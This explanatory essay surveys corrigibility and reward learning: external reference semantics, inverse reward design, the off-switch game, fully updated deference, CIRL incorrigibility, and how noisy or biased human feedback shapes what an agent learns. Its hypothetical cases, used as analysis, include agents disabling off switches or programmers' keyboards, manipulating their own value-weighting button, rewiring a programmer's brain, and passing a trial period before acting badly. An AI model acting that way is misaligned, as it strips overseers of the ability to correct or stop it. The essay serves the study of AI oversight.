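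Doubt about the description doesn't affect most choices, because it lowers the value of every option about equally. But it matters when an option would cut the agent off from information about the standard. Suppose asking the programmers would settle the description, and the agent would then have a 90% chance of matching the corrected version. Asking would raise its chance of success from 81% to 90%, so an agent that disabled the programmers' keyboard would give up nine percentage points.

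An agent can see that it would help to learn more about the standard without knowing what is wrong with its current description. It can reason in general terms that an agent that knows more about the standard is more likely to meet it. A simpler agent can compare specific cases. For example, if Friendliness is either A or B, asking might give the agent a 90% chance of choosing correctly whichever it is, while guessing gives it 50%.

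On this account, the agent accepts correction because doing so serves its goal, so it needs no separate rule to please its programmers. Yudkowsky thought such a rule would be dangerous, and gave the example of an AI that decides to maximize its programmer's satisfaction by rewiring the programmer's brain.

### Who vouches for the teacher

The calculation depends on the agent's belief that programmers rarely say false things, which a new agent gets from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular but argues that the agent can test the belief. If the programmers give 100 statements a probability of 95% each and 95 of them are true, the programmers were as reliable as they claimed. If they call statements 99% certain and one in five is false, the agent will learn to read "99%" as "80%", so programmers gain nothing by exaggerating for emphasis.

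This reply works best for statements that the agent can check independently. The tomato picker can cut open a fruit to check a teacher's answer, but the agent has no similar way to check whether a plan is Friendly. It would have to rely on how accurate the programmers have been on other subjects, and people who are reliable about tomatoes may still be wrong about what benefits humanity.

Reassurance also has no effect on an agent that already has some reason for distrust. Suppose the agent gives a probability *u* to the hypothesis that its programmer would call any plan Friendly, whatever the facts. The chance of hearing "Friendly" about an unFriendly plan is then at least *u*, and the chance of hearing it about a Friendly plan is at most 1. So

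$$\frac{P(\text{programmer says Friendly} \mid \text{X is Friendly})}{P(\text{programmer says Friendly} \mid \text{X is unFriendly})} \le \frac{1}{u}$$

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI reads about human nature on the internet and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. With *u* = 0.002, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 500. From even odds, this limits the probability to 500/501, or 99.8%, which is the cap he gives. For a claim that the agent initially considered 10% probable, the limit is 98.2%. An agent with the same doubt about its programmers' objections could not reach the ratio of 9,000 in the worked example.

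The programmer can't remove the cap by adding "and I am reliable", because an unreliable programmer would be just as likely to say this, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Repeating the original statement fails for the same reason. Writing the assurance into the source code works only until the agent realizes who wrote the code.

A lie damages an agent's trust in its teacher more than an honest mistake does. If glare causes a teacher to misjudge one tomato, the agent learns little about the teacher's other answers. A lie suggests a motive that could affect many of them. Suppose the tomato-picking agent is 99% sure that its teacher is honest and makes false statements 1% of the time. It sees a 1% chance that the teacher is instead paid by the crate and makes false statements half the time. The agent therefore expects about 1.5% of statements to be false. After it catches one false statement,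 the probability that the teacher is dishonest rises to 34%, and the agent expects about 17% of later statements to be false.

The agent would also have reason to doubt any method the same teacher had taught it for finding errors. Yudkowsky calls a discovery that undermines this much of an agent's outlook a *philosophical crisis*, and insists that programmers be honest with the agent. How well the agent recovers depends on whether it has evidence about the standard that did not come from the people who lied.

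### Probabilities that are only weights

A system can appear to follow this proposal without having an external standard. A builder could attach a number to each possible goal, let the teacher's signals raise or lower the numbers, and call them probabilities. Yudkowsky warned that the result might be only a system with several goals of adjustable strength. The signals that adjust the goals would then become its real goal.

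Suppose the picker could collect 100 red tomatoes or 40 soft ones in a day, and a teacher's button moves all the weight to redness. If the picker scores each future by the weights it will have in that future, it can raise its score by pressing the button itself. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this kind of problem in agents that select their values as new information comes in.

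An agent that uses real probabilities gains nothing from this behaviour. The average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the probability it has now. In the worked example, the agent has a 72.1% chance of hearing "Friendly", a 9.0% chance of hearing "unFriendly" and an 18.9% chance of hearing nothing. The weighted average of the three resulting probabilities is exactly 90%, its current probability. The agent therefore can't expect to raise the probability that X is Friendly by asking about it. Forcing the answer doesn't work either, because a forced reply would come whether or not X is Friendly, and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

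Yudkowsky also considers whether an agent could form expectations about a standard before anyone tells it the answer. He imagines programmers telling a traffic controller, one vehicle at a time, that each of thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. Then an accident stops the programmers from giving an instruction for vehicle 4,145. If their statements were evidence about a standard with some regularity, the controller can infer that 40 is probably right for this vehicle too. If the standard is by definition whatever the programmers say, the controller may be able to predict what they would say, but there is no right answer until they say it.

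### Later doubts about the proposal

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looked back on his search for a goal that people could correct and that would survive an AI's changes to its own code. He still thought he had been right to ask what would happen if the programmers made a mistake the first time, but he judged that his earlier theory was "not even close" to right.

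External reference semantics is incomplete because it tells the agent that programmers know about Friendliness, but not how they know or what they know about. The 2004 essay proposes that the standard be what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes agreed. For example, suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His request is good evidence of what he decided, but he wants the box with the diamond.

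The new standard is more attractive than Fred's literal request, though harder to check. Fred can open the boxes, but nobody can observe what a wiser humanity would want. Yudkowsky thought it might be necessary to appoint a *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the system.

The next year, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*, that he wanted a mathematical proof that an AI would keep its goal while it improved itself. He saw that such a proof could succeed and still be useless, because the AI might provably keep maximizing its "reward channel" after that term had come to mean an internal counter instead of the green button that people press. He described the connection between human intentions and human designs as "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable". He wanted the AI to examine the whole causal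 process from the programmers' intentions to its own code and confirm, with a probability of perhaps 90%, that the code matched those intentions, but he was still trying to work out how it could do this.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) later turned a similar idea into an algorithm. A robot normally treats its *reward function*, a formula that scores its behaviour, as the definition of its goal. The algorithm instead treats the formula as evidence about what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the formula gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that takes the formula literally may drive into the lava.

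They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environment she has in mind. If *w* is the true reward, *w̃* is the written one and *M* is the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, M) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde{w}, M)}$$

Here *V* is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β = 1 and one formula would give Alice three more units of what she wants than another, she is e³, or about 20, times as likely to write it. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior to get a probability for each possible true reward.

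There is no lava in the training environment, so a penalty for lava would not change the robot's behaviour there. Alice is therefore equally likely to write the same formula whether she hates lava or doesn't care about it, and the robot remains uncertain about lava while learning what she thinks of grass. The same reasoning applies in a greenhouse with only red tomatoes. If the builders write "one point for each red fruit", their choice of "red" is no evidence against "ripe", because the robot would pick the same fruit if they had written "one point for each ripe fruit".

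Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot drew a sample of rewards from its posterior and planned for the worst of them. Planning for the average would have ignored the uncertainty, because the robot would have acted as if it were certain of the average reward. The method avoided lava more often than the literal reading did, even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of the terrain. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

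Planning for the worst case can mean leaving fruit that the designer wanted picked. Suppose the picker gains a point for each correct fruit and loses one for each wrong fruit. A ripe Emerald is worth +1 if the goal is ripeness and −1 if it is redness. The cautious picker leaves it on the vine, as the literal picker does, but has a reason to ask which goal is meant. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach by having the agent ask the designer questions.

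The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is reasonably close to the true reward. If a robot can score terrain only by its red, green and blue values, none of its candidates may represent what Alice wants. The model also assumes that the designer's errors are fairly simple and independent, so it does not cover errors that are all biased in the same direction.

### The off-switch game

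In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*, which the robot doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and press the off switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone:

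$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the robot's other two options. Waiting has the advantage because the human chooses according to the actual value of *U*, while the robot must make one choice for all the values it considers possible. If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

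Suppose the picker estimates that harvesting a whole row has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Harvesting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the picker waits, the human prevents the bad harvest, and the expected value is 9.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the picker becomes more confident. If the chance of a bad harvest is only 0.1%, acting at once is worth 9.94 and waiting is worth 9.99. But if the human wrongly stops one good harvest in 100, waiting is worth only 9.89, so the picker does better by disabling the switch. At 90% confidence, waiting for the same human is worth 8.91, more than twice as much as acting at once.

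The robot's incentive to leave the switch working therefore depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the other extreme with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value. In the researchers' simulations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

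Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of robot beliefs and human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is not fully rational, but does not show that it is sufficient. Its model assumes that the human and the robot share a known prior, which the paper notes is unlikely in practice.

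### When the agent has nothing left to learn

If an agent defers because people know something that it doesn't, it may do better to learn that thing and then stop deferring. The LessWrong article *updated deference* sets out this objection, known as *fully updated deference*. An AI could observe people until it had learned all it expected to learn about its ideal target, and it would then have no further reason to let them switch it off. The picker's advantage from waiting would shrink in the same way, from 5 to 0.05 and eventually to nothing.

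Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized part of this problem. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide.

An agent that had learned the correct standard would need little correction, although people might still know facts about the situation that it didn't. An agent that has become confident in the wrong standard is dangerous because, by its own calculations, it has the same reason to stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but nothing it learned about the colour would make it reconsider the paperclips.

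*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can happen through a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the human knows. The human can advise the robot which action to take.

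In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate +54 where the true value is −50. Since 2 and 54 are both greater than 1, the faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it about the hidden fact. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases together can contribute at most 1.45, so people would do better not to play.

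Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the shutdown order is only more evidence about the same fact. Carey then considers several repairs:

- **Forced shutdown:** If the robot has to shut down when ordered, the human can request the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys. The expected value rises to 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot will take it.
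- **A large reward for shutting down:** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one, and nobody gains anything.
- **Compensation:** The robot receives as much for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

Another safeguard requires the robot to obey for a trial period, and to keep deferring afterwards if its model failed to predict the human's actions. Suppose the robot has a single concept that covers both a good action and a bad one. The human always chooses the good action, and the robot records each prediction as perfect. When the trial ends, it performs the bad action. The test can't reveal the fault because the robot uses the same faulty concept to score its predictions.

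One reply is that the agent needs a better prior. If it gave some probability to every standard that might be correct, and learned properly from the evidence, it would be less likely to become confident in a false one. Carey agrees that the original theorems hold if the prior and the reward model are free of errors. But he argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would have to use shortcuts that could contain errors.

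*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent does shut down when asked. Among other things, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what the human has observed. Some of these conditions are hard to guarantee in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result for agents that simply maximize expected reward according to their beliefs. Its setting includes an action that replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice any reward it could otherwise earn.

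Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if much of the rest of the system were wrong. The agent would also need a reason not to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

Treating a goal as a hypothesis can still help despite this objection, since an agent with a fixed description of its goal has even less reason to accept correction. But uncertainty protects people only from errors that the agent's hypotheses allow it to recognize. For other errors, people need a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's own concepts.

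### The pointers problem

The proposal also assumes that the agent's hypotheses are about something outside the agent. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth questions this assumption for human values. People care about things such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, which are *latent variables* in their models of the world, meaning that people infer them from what they see and hear. Yet people care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, even though they may never find out.

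Suppose an AI tries to learn what people value by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. They rank a world low only when the pictures show news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It would have learned how people judge worlds from pictures instead of what they care about in the worlds themselves.

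This mistake has a clear correct answer, but other human concepts may not refer to anything. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, an AI can't satisfy the wish by learning more about ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it adopts the person's model of the world, but a better model may not include the thing the person cares about. Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts do correspond to real patterns. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognize, because studying one tree reveals something about others. We lack a general way to tell which concepts have a counterpart in the world, and what that counterpart is.

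A commenter on the post replied that designers should not impose a general solution. People already revise their ideas when something they value turns out not to exist. The commenter argued that an AI should learn which ways of handling such cases people would endorse, which may differ from what they do in practice.

Suppose a gardener asks the picker to take only tomatoes that have absorbed enough moonlight. No instrument will detect that property, but the picker may discover that the fruit he likes best has spent longest on the vine. It could then pick by time on the vine, or first tell him that moonlight makes no difference. More measurements of the tomatoes won't show which option the gardener would prefer, so the picker would need evidence about how he wants it to handle his mistakes.

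## What a teacher's signal is evidence of

An agent can learn from a teacher saying "ripe" only if it has some idea of when this teacher says it. If she says it about every fruit, the word is no evidence of ripeness. Feedback therefore grounds a concept only through a *likelihood model*, which gives the probability of each signal under each hypothesis about what the teacher is responding to. Yudkowsky's example of 100,000 worlds used a model of this kind with invented numbers. Other researchers have worked out formulas that cover many kinds of feedback.

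### Labels, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Suppose the picker can identify ripe fruit with a sugar meter, but can't yet tell whether a new teacher uses "ripe" to mean ripe or red. It starts by giving each meaning a probability of one half.

The simplest model of a label assumes that the teacher misapplies her own standard at a single error rate *e*. Her answer then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 when *e* is 10%. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) distinguishes this model from one with separate error rates for the two kinds of item. The second model is the one needed for the greenhouse teacher from the first calculation, who missed 10% of ripe fruit and wrongly accepted 20% of unripe fruit.

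In a comparison, the teacher picks the better of two options. The usual model, called the Bradley-Terry formula, is the one that reward models in RLHF use, with an added number β for how reliably the teacher picks the better option. If *r* is the value of an option by her standard, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

A demonstration is a choice among far more options, because the teacher could have done the task in many other ways. Working back from behaviour to the reward behind it is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The Bayesian version assumes a noisily rational teacher, who usually does what is best by her own standard but sometimes does something worse. If she demonstrates a course of action ξ, then

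$$P(r \mid \xi) \propto \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta r(\xi')}}\,P(r)$$

where the sum covers every course of action open to her.

The two formulas have the same form, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend it to almost any signal. They treat a signal as a choice *c* from a set of options *C*. A function ψ translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the robot can evaluate it:

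$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

They call ψ a "grounding function", which is a narrower use of the word than the one here.

To apply this to tomatoes, let a fruit that meets the teacher's standard be worth 1 and any other fruit 0. Let β be about 2.2, so that each extra unit of value makes an option nine times as likely. The teacher might then do any of the following:

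- **Label:** She calls a ripe Emerald "ripe".
- **Comparison:** She picks a ripe Emerald over an unripe green fruit, or over a ripe red one.
- **Correction:** The picker's arm is moving towards one of ten green fruits, and she pushes it to the only ripe Emerald among them.
- **Demonstration:** She has time to harvest one of three rows. The first has three ripe Emeralds and a ripe red fruit, the second has two ripe red fruits, and the third has only unripe green fruit. She harvests the first.

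| Signal | Probability if she means ripeness | Probability if she means redness | Likelihood ratio | New probability of ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Comparison with an unripe green fruit | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Comparison with a ripe red fruit | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Correction | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Demonstration | 99% | 10% | 10 | 91% |

The strength of the correction as evidence depends heavily on what else the teacher could have done. If a stem had blocked her way to eight of the ten fruits, leaving only the Emerald and the fruit the arm was already approaching, the same push would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 5. Jeon and colleagues recognize that when the set of options is implicit, the robot has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward.

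Under this approach, behaviour that nobody meant as teaching is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do. Shoes lined up neatly by the door are evidence that someone cares about neatness, because they rarely end up that way by chance.

The agent also has to assume a value for β. If β is 0, the teacher chooses at random and every likelihood ratio is 1. If β is extremely large, the agent treats each choice as perfect and rules out any standard by which another option was better. One mistake by the teacher could then permanently eliminate the correct standard.

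### Teaching one feature at a time

These formulas can only choose among standards that the agent can represent. If the picker has concepts for colour and size but none for ripeness, the teacher's corrections will look erratic to it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a robot arm that checks for such gaps. When a person pushes the arm, the robot compares her effort with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. If she used much more than that, the robot estimates a low β, infers that she may care about something it has no feature for, and asks her to teach it a new feature.

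She does this with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until it is far enough. The robot assumes that the feature weakens steadily along the path, so every earlier position has more of it than every later one. A trace of 31 positions, about the average length, gives 465 such comparisons. A neural network learns from them using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature's strength in place of the total reward. A second term in the training pushes all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

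A tomato grower could do the same by lining up ten fruits from ripest to least ripe, which would give 45 comparisons. If all ten were red varieties, the picker could learn redness instead of ripeness, so the grower would need to put an Emerald at the ripe end. Bobu and colleagues had a similar problem. Their robot's input included both positions and orientations, and accidental correlations between the two made features hard to learn, so they trained each feature on only positions or only orientations.

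Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In one set of experiments, the robot was missing one feature. When an expert taught the robot, their method learned a reward closer to the true one than the network did at every amount of data, even though a demonstration contained about twice as many recorded positions as a trace. This advantage remained when the traces came from 12 novices using a simulator and the network still learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

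In the other set, the robot started with no features. For a reward made of three features, the new method used up to 30 traces and 3 full demonstrations, or roughly 1,100 recorded positions. The comparison method used up to 30 demonstrations, or roughly 1,900 positions, but the new method still came closer to the true reward. The reduction in data was smaller for a reward that depended only on height above a table, which the comparison method eventually learned well.

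But when the novices' traces supplied all the features, the method had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the simulator was to blame, because people had to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse. The novices had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas a person who wants a robot to respect her comfort may not know what path to trace.

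### What noise costs

Noise slows learning but doesn't change what the agent eventually learns, provided the errors are independent. Suppose 60% of glossy tomatoes are ripe and 40% of dull ones are. With correct labels, the agent must detect a difference of 20 percentage points. A teacher who gives the wrong answer 40% of the time will call 52% of the glossy tomatoes ripe and 48% of the dull ones, a difference of only 4 points.

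In general, an error rate of *e* shrinks a difference by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the cost of noise is roughly

$$\frac{\text{labels needed with errors}}{\text{labels needed without errors}} \approx \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Error rate | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
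|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |

The rule works best for weak patterns such as glossiness. Noise does more harm when the pattern is perfect, because without noise a single label could rule out a false hypothesis. The formula also gives the same result for error rates of 10% and 90%. A teacher who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, but only if the agent knows which it has.

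### Estimating error rates without an answer key

An agent could measure a teacher's error rate by comparing her answers with the truth, but if it knew the truth it would hardly need her. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way round this. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method needs several people to judge the same items. For tomatoes and yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

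1. Guess how accurate each teacher is on ripe and on unripe fruit. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version that starts from random values between 50% and 100%.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate the probability that each fruit is ripe by multiplying the teachers' likelihood ratios.
3. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each teacher's accuracy again. A fruit with a 94% probability of being ripe counts as 0.94 of a ripe fruit and 0.06 of an unripe one.
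4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers barely change.

This may look circular, but the rates at which teachers agree contain real information about their errors. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a single error rate. If two teachers err independently and agree on a share *a* of the fruit, then

$$2a_{\text{Ana,Ben}} - 1 = (1 - 2e_{\text{Ana}})(1 - 2e_{\text{Ben}})$$

and likewise for the other pairs. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the fruit, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%, the left sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*e*)² = 0.64 for Ana, so her error rate is 10%. Ben's comes out at 20% and Cleo's at 30%. The agent has learned how reliable each of them is without cutting open a single tomato.

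It can then weight their answers accordingly. If Ana calls a fruit ripe and the other two call it unripe, a majority vote gives "unripe". In the weighted calculation, Ana's answer counts for almost as much as the other two combined. With even prior odds, the odds that the fruit is ripe are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96, which is a 49% chance.

The method can't distinguish three teachers who are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time from three who are wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because both groups would have the same rates of agreement. The agent therefore has to assume that most teachers do better than chance. With only two teachers, it can't work out both error rates from their single rate of agreement. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined the labels of two AI classifiers, started the procedure from 400 human-labelled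 examples. Repeating the steps may also lead to a poor solution. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that a modified version accurately recovers both the labels and the workers' abilities under the model's assumptions.

The most important assumption is that, for a given true answer, one teacher's mistakes don't make another's more likely. If Cleo copied Ben, the two would always agree, and the same arithmetic would give Ben and Cleo error rates of zero and raise Ana's from 10% to 26%. Teachers who share a mistaken belief break the assumption in a similar way.

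### Mislabelled concepts in a neural network

Noisy labels can also damage the concepts inside a network. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, such as "grey back", and then uses only those predictions to choose an answer, such as a species of bird. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, then trained such models on 200 bird species with 112 concepts.

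| Concept labels flipped | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on species | Accuracy on species after people correct every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A concept accuracy of 85.4% means about 16 wrong concepts per bird instead of 4. The last column shows how far a person can repair the model by replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones. At 40% noise, this restores only about half the answers, because the part of the model that predicts species from concepts also learned from the flipped labels.

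The researchers flipped the labels for every concept at the same rate, but about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model was right about these only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for recognizing the species were all in the less accurate group.

Park and colleagues suggest that label noise may make rare concepts harder to learn because the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 20 birds in 1,000 have a certain marking. If 40% of the labels flip, 12 of those birds keep the label, and 392 of the 980 birds without the marking gain it. Only 3% of the birds labelled as having the marking then really have it. With 10% noise, the share is still only 16%.

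The effect also seems to depend on the amount of data. The bird set has about 30 training images per species, and flipping 30% of its labels lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 9.4 points on a set of animal photographs with roughly 750 images per animal, including test images. The two sets differ in other ways, but the smaller drop is consistent with random errors averaging out.

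Park and colleagues repaired some of the damage by using a training method that favours solutions whose performance changes little when the network's parameters shift slightly, then replacing the model's predictions for the ten concepts it was least sure of with the true values. This raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 85.1% with 20% noise, but accuracy reached only 12.4% with 40% noise.

### How often human raters agree

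Real raters' error rates are hard to measure without an answer key, but how often the raters agree gives a rough estimate. If two raters have the same error rate *e* and agree at rate *a*, the formula for Ana and Ben becomes 2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)². Noise then multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(2*a* − 1).

Recent measurements cover very different tasks. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI systems on professional work, experts checked results against objective criteria, such as whether a value was computed correctly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models had answered medical questions correctly. Graders for *GDPval* (2025) compared pieces of work from their own occupations, often spending more than an hour on each comparison. Graders for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of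 two arguments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between chatbot answers, then repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

| Judgement | Agreement | Implied error rate | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.0 times |
| Correctness of medical answers (*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*) | 84% | 9% | 1.5 times |
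| Quality of professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 18% | 2.4 times |
| Own preference, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| Persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 33% | 8.3 times |

The first column of numbers shows the agreement the studies measured. The second shows error rates calculated by assuming that each item has one right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. If both assumptions hold, most of these raters are noisy but usable, and a few times as much data would make up for their errors.

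Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two teachers who each label 90% of the fruit unripe at random will agree on about 82% of it. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians' 84% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.61.

Some published agreement figures are high partly because the researchers removed ratings that disagreed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, after keeping the three ratings that agreed best on each item and dropping items on which even those three differed widely. A strict definition of agreement lowers the figure. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that all five judges agreed on only about 25% of items, but five people who each err 20% of the time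 on yes-or-no questions would agree unanimously on only about a third of them.

A single error rate per rater also describes much of this disagreement poorly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed physicians' grades of AI answers to health questions. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, but consistent differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers, partly because a case with split grades counts as borderline. A smaller effect remained when the researchers partly corrected for this.

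The Bradley-Terry formula handles borderline cases better than a fixed error rate because it predicts near-random choices when two options are almost equal. In the memory study, people repeated 74% of the choices they had felt strongly about and only 59% of the others. Better information may also reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference.

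When two answers are equally good, raters who have to choose one will often disagree without either being wrong. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. If the question is about the year of Malaysia's independence, for instance, 1957 is right for Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. On 79% of 107 prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The written reasons they gave are better evidence that several answers were defensible.

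Other ratings may not reflect any settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that errors like these were more likely in one direction than the other, so they would not average out. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. One possible reason for the lower scores is that careless ratings drift towards the middle of the scale, which would make very harmful prompts seem less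 harmful. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not correct this bias, whatever its cause.

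## How bias in feedback changes what is learned

Suppose eleven teachers judge every tomato, each makes mistakes independently 10% of the time, and the picker goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least six teachers misjudge the same fruit, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Suppose also that all eleven have only grown red varieties, and that 5% of the fruit are ripe Emeralds, which they all take to be unripe. Adding more such teachers would further reduce the errors from independent mistakes, but the majority would still judge the Emeralds unripe.

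| Teachers asked | Majority wrong, independent mistakes only | Majority wrong, with the shared mistake as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 5.00% |

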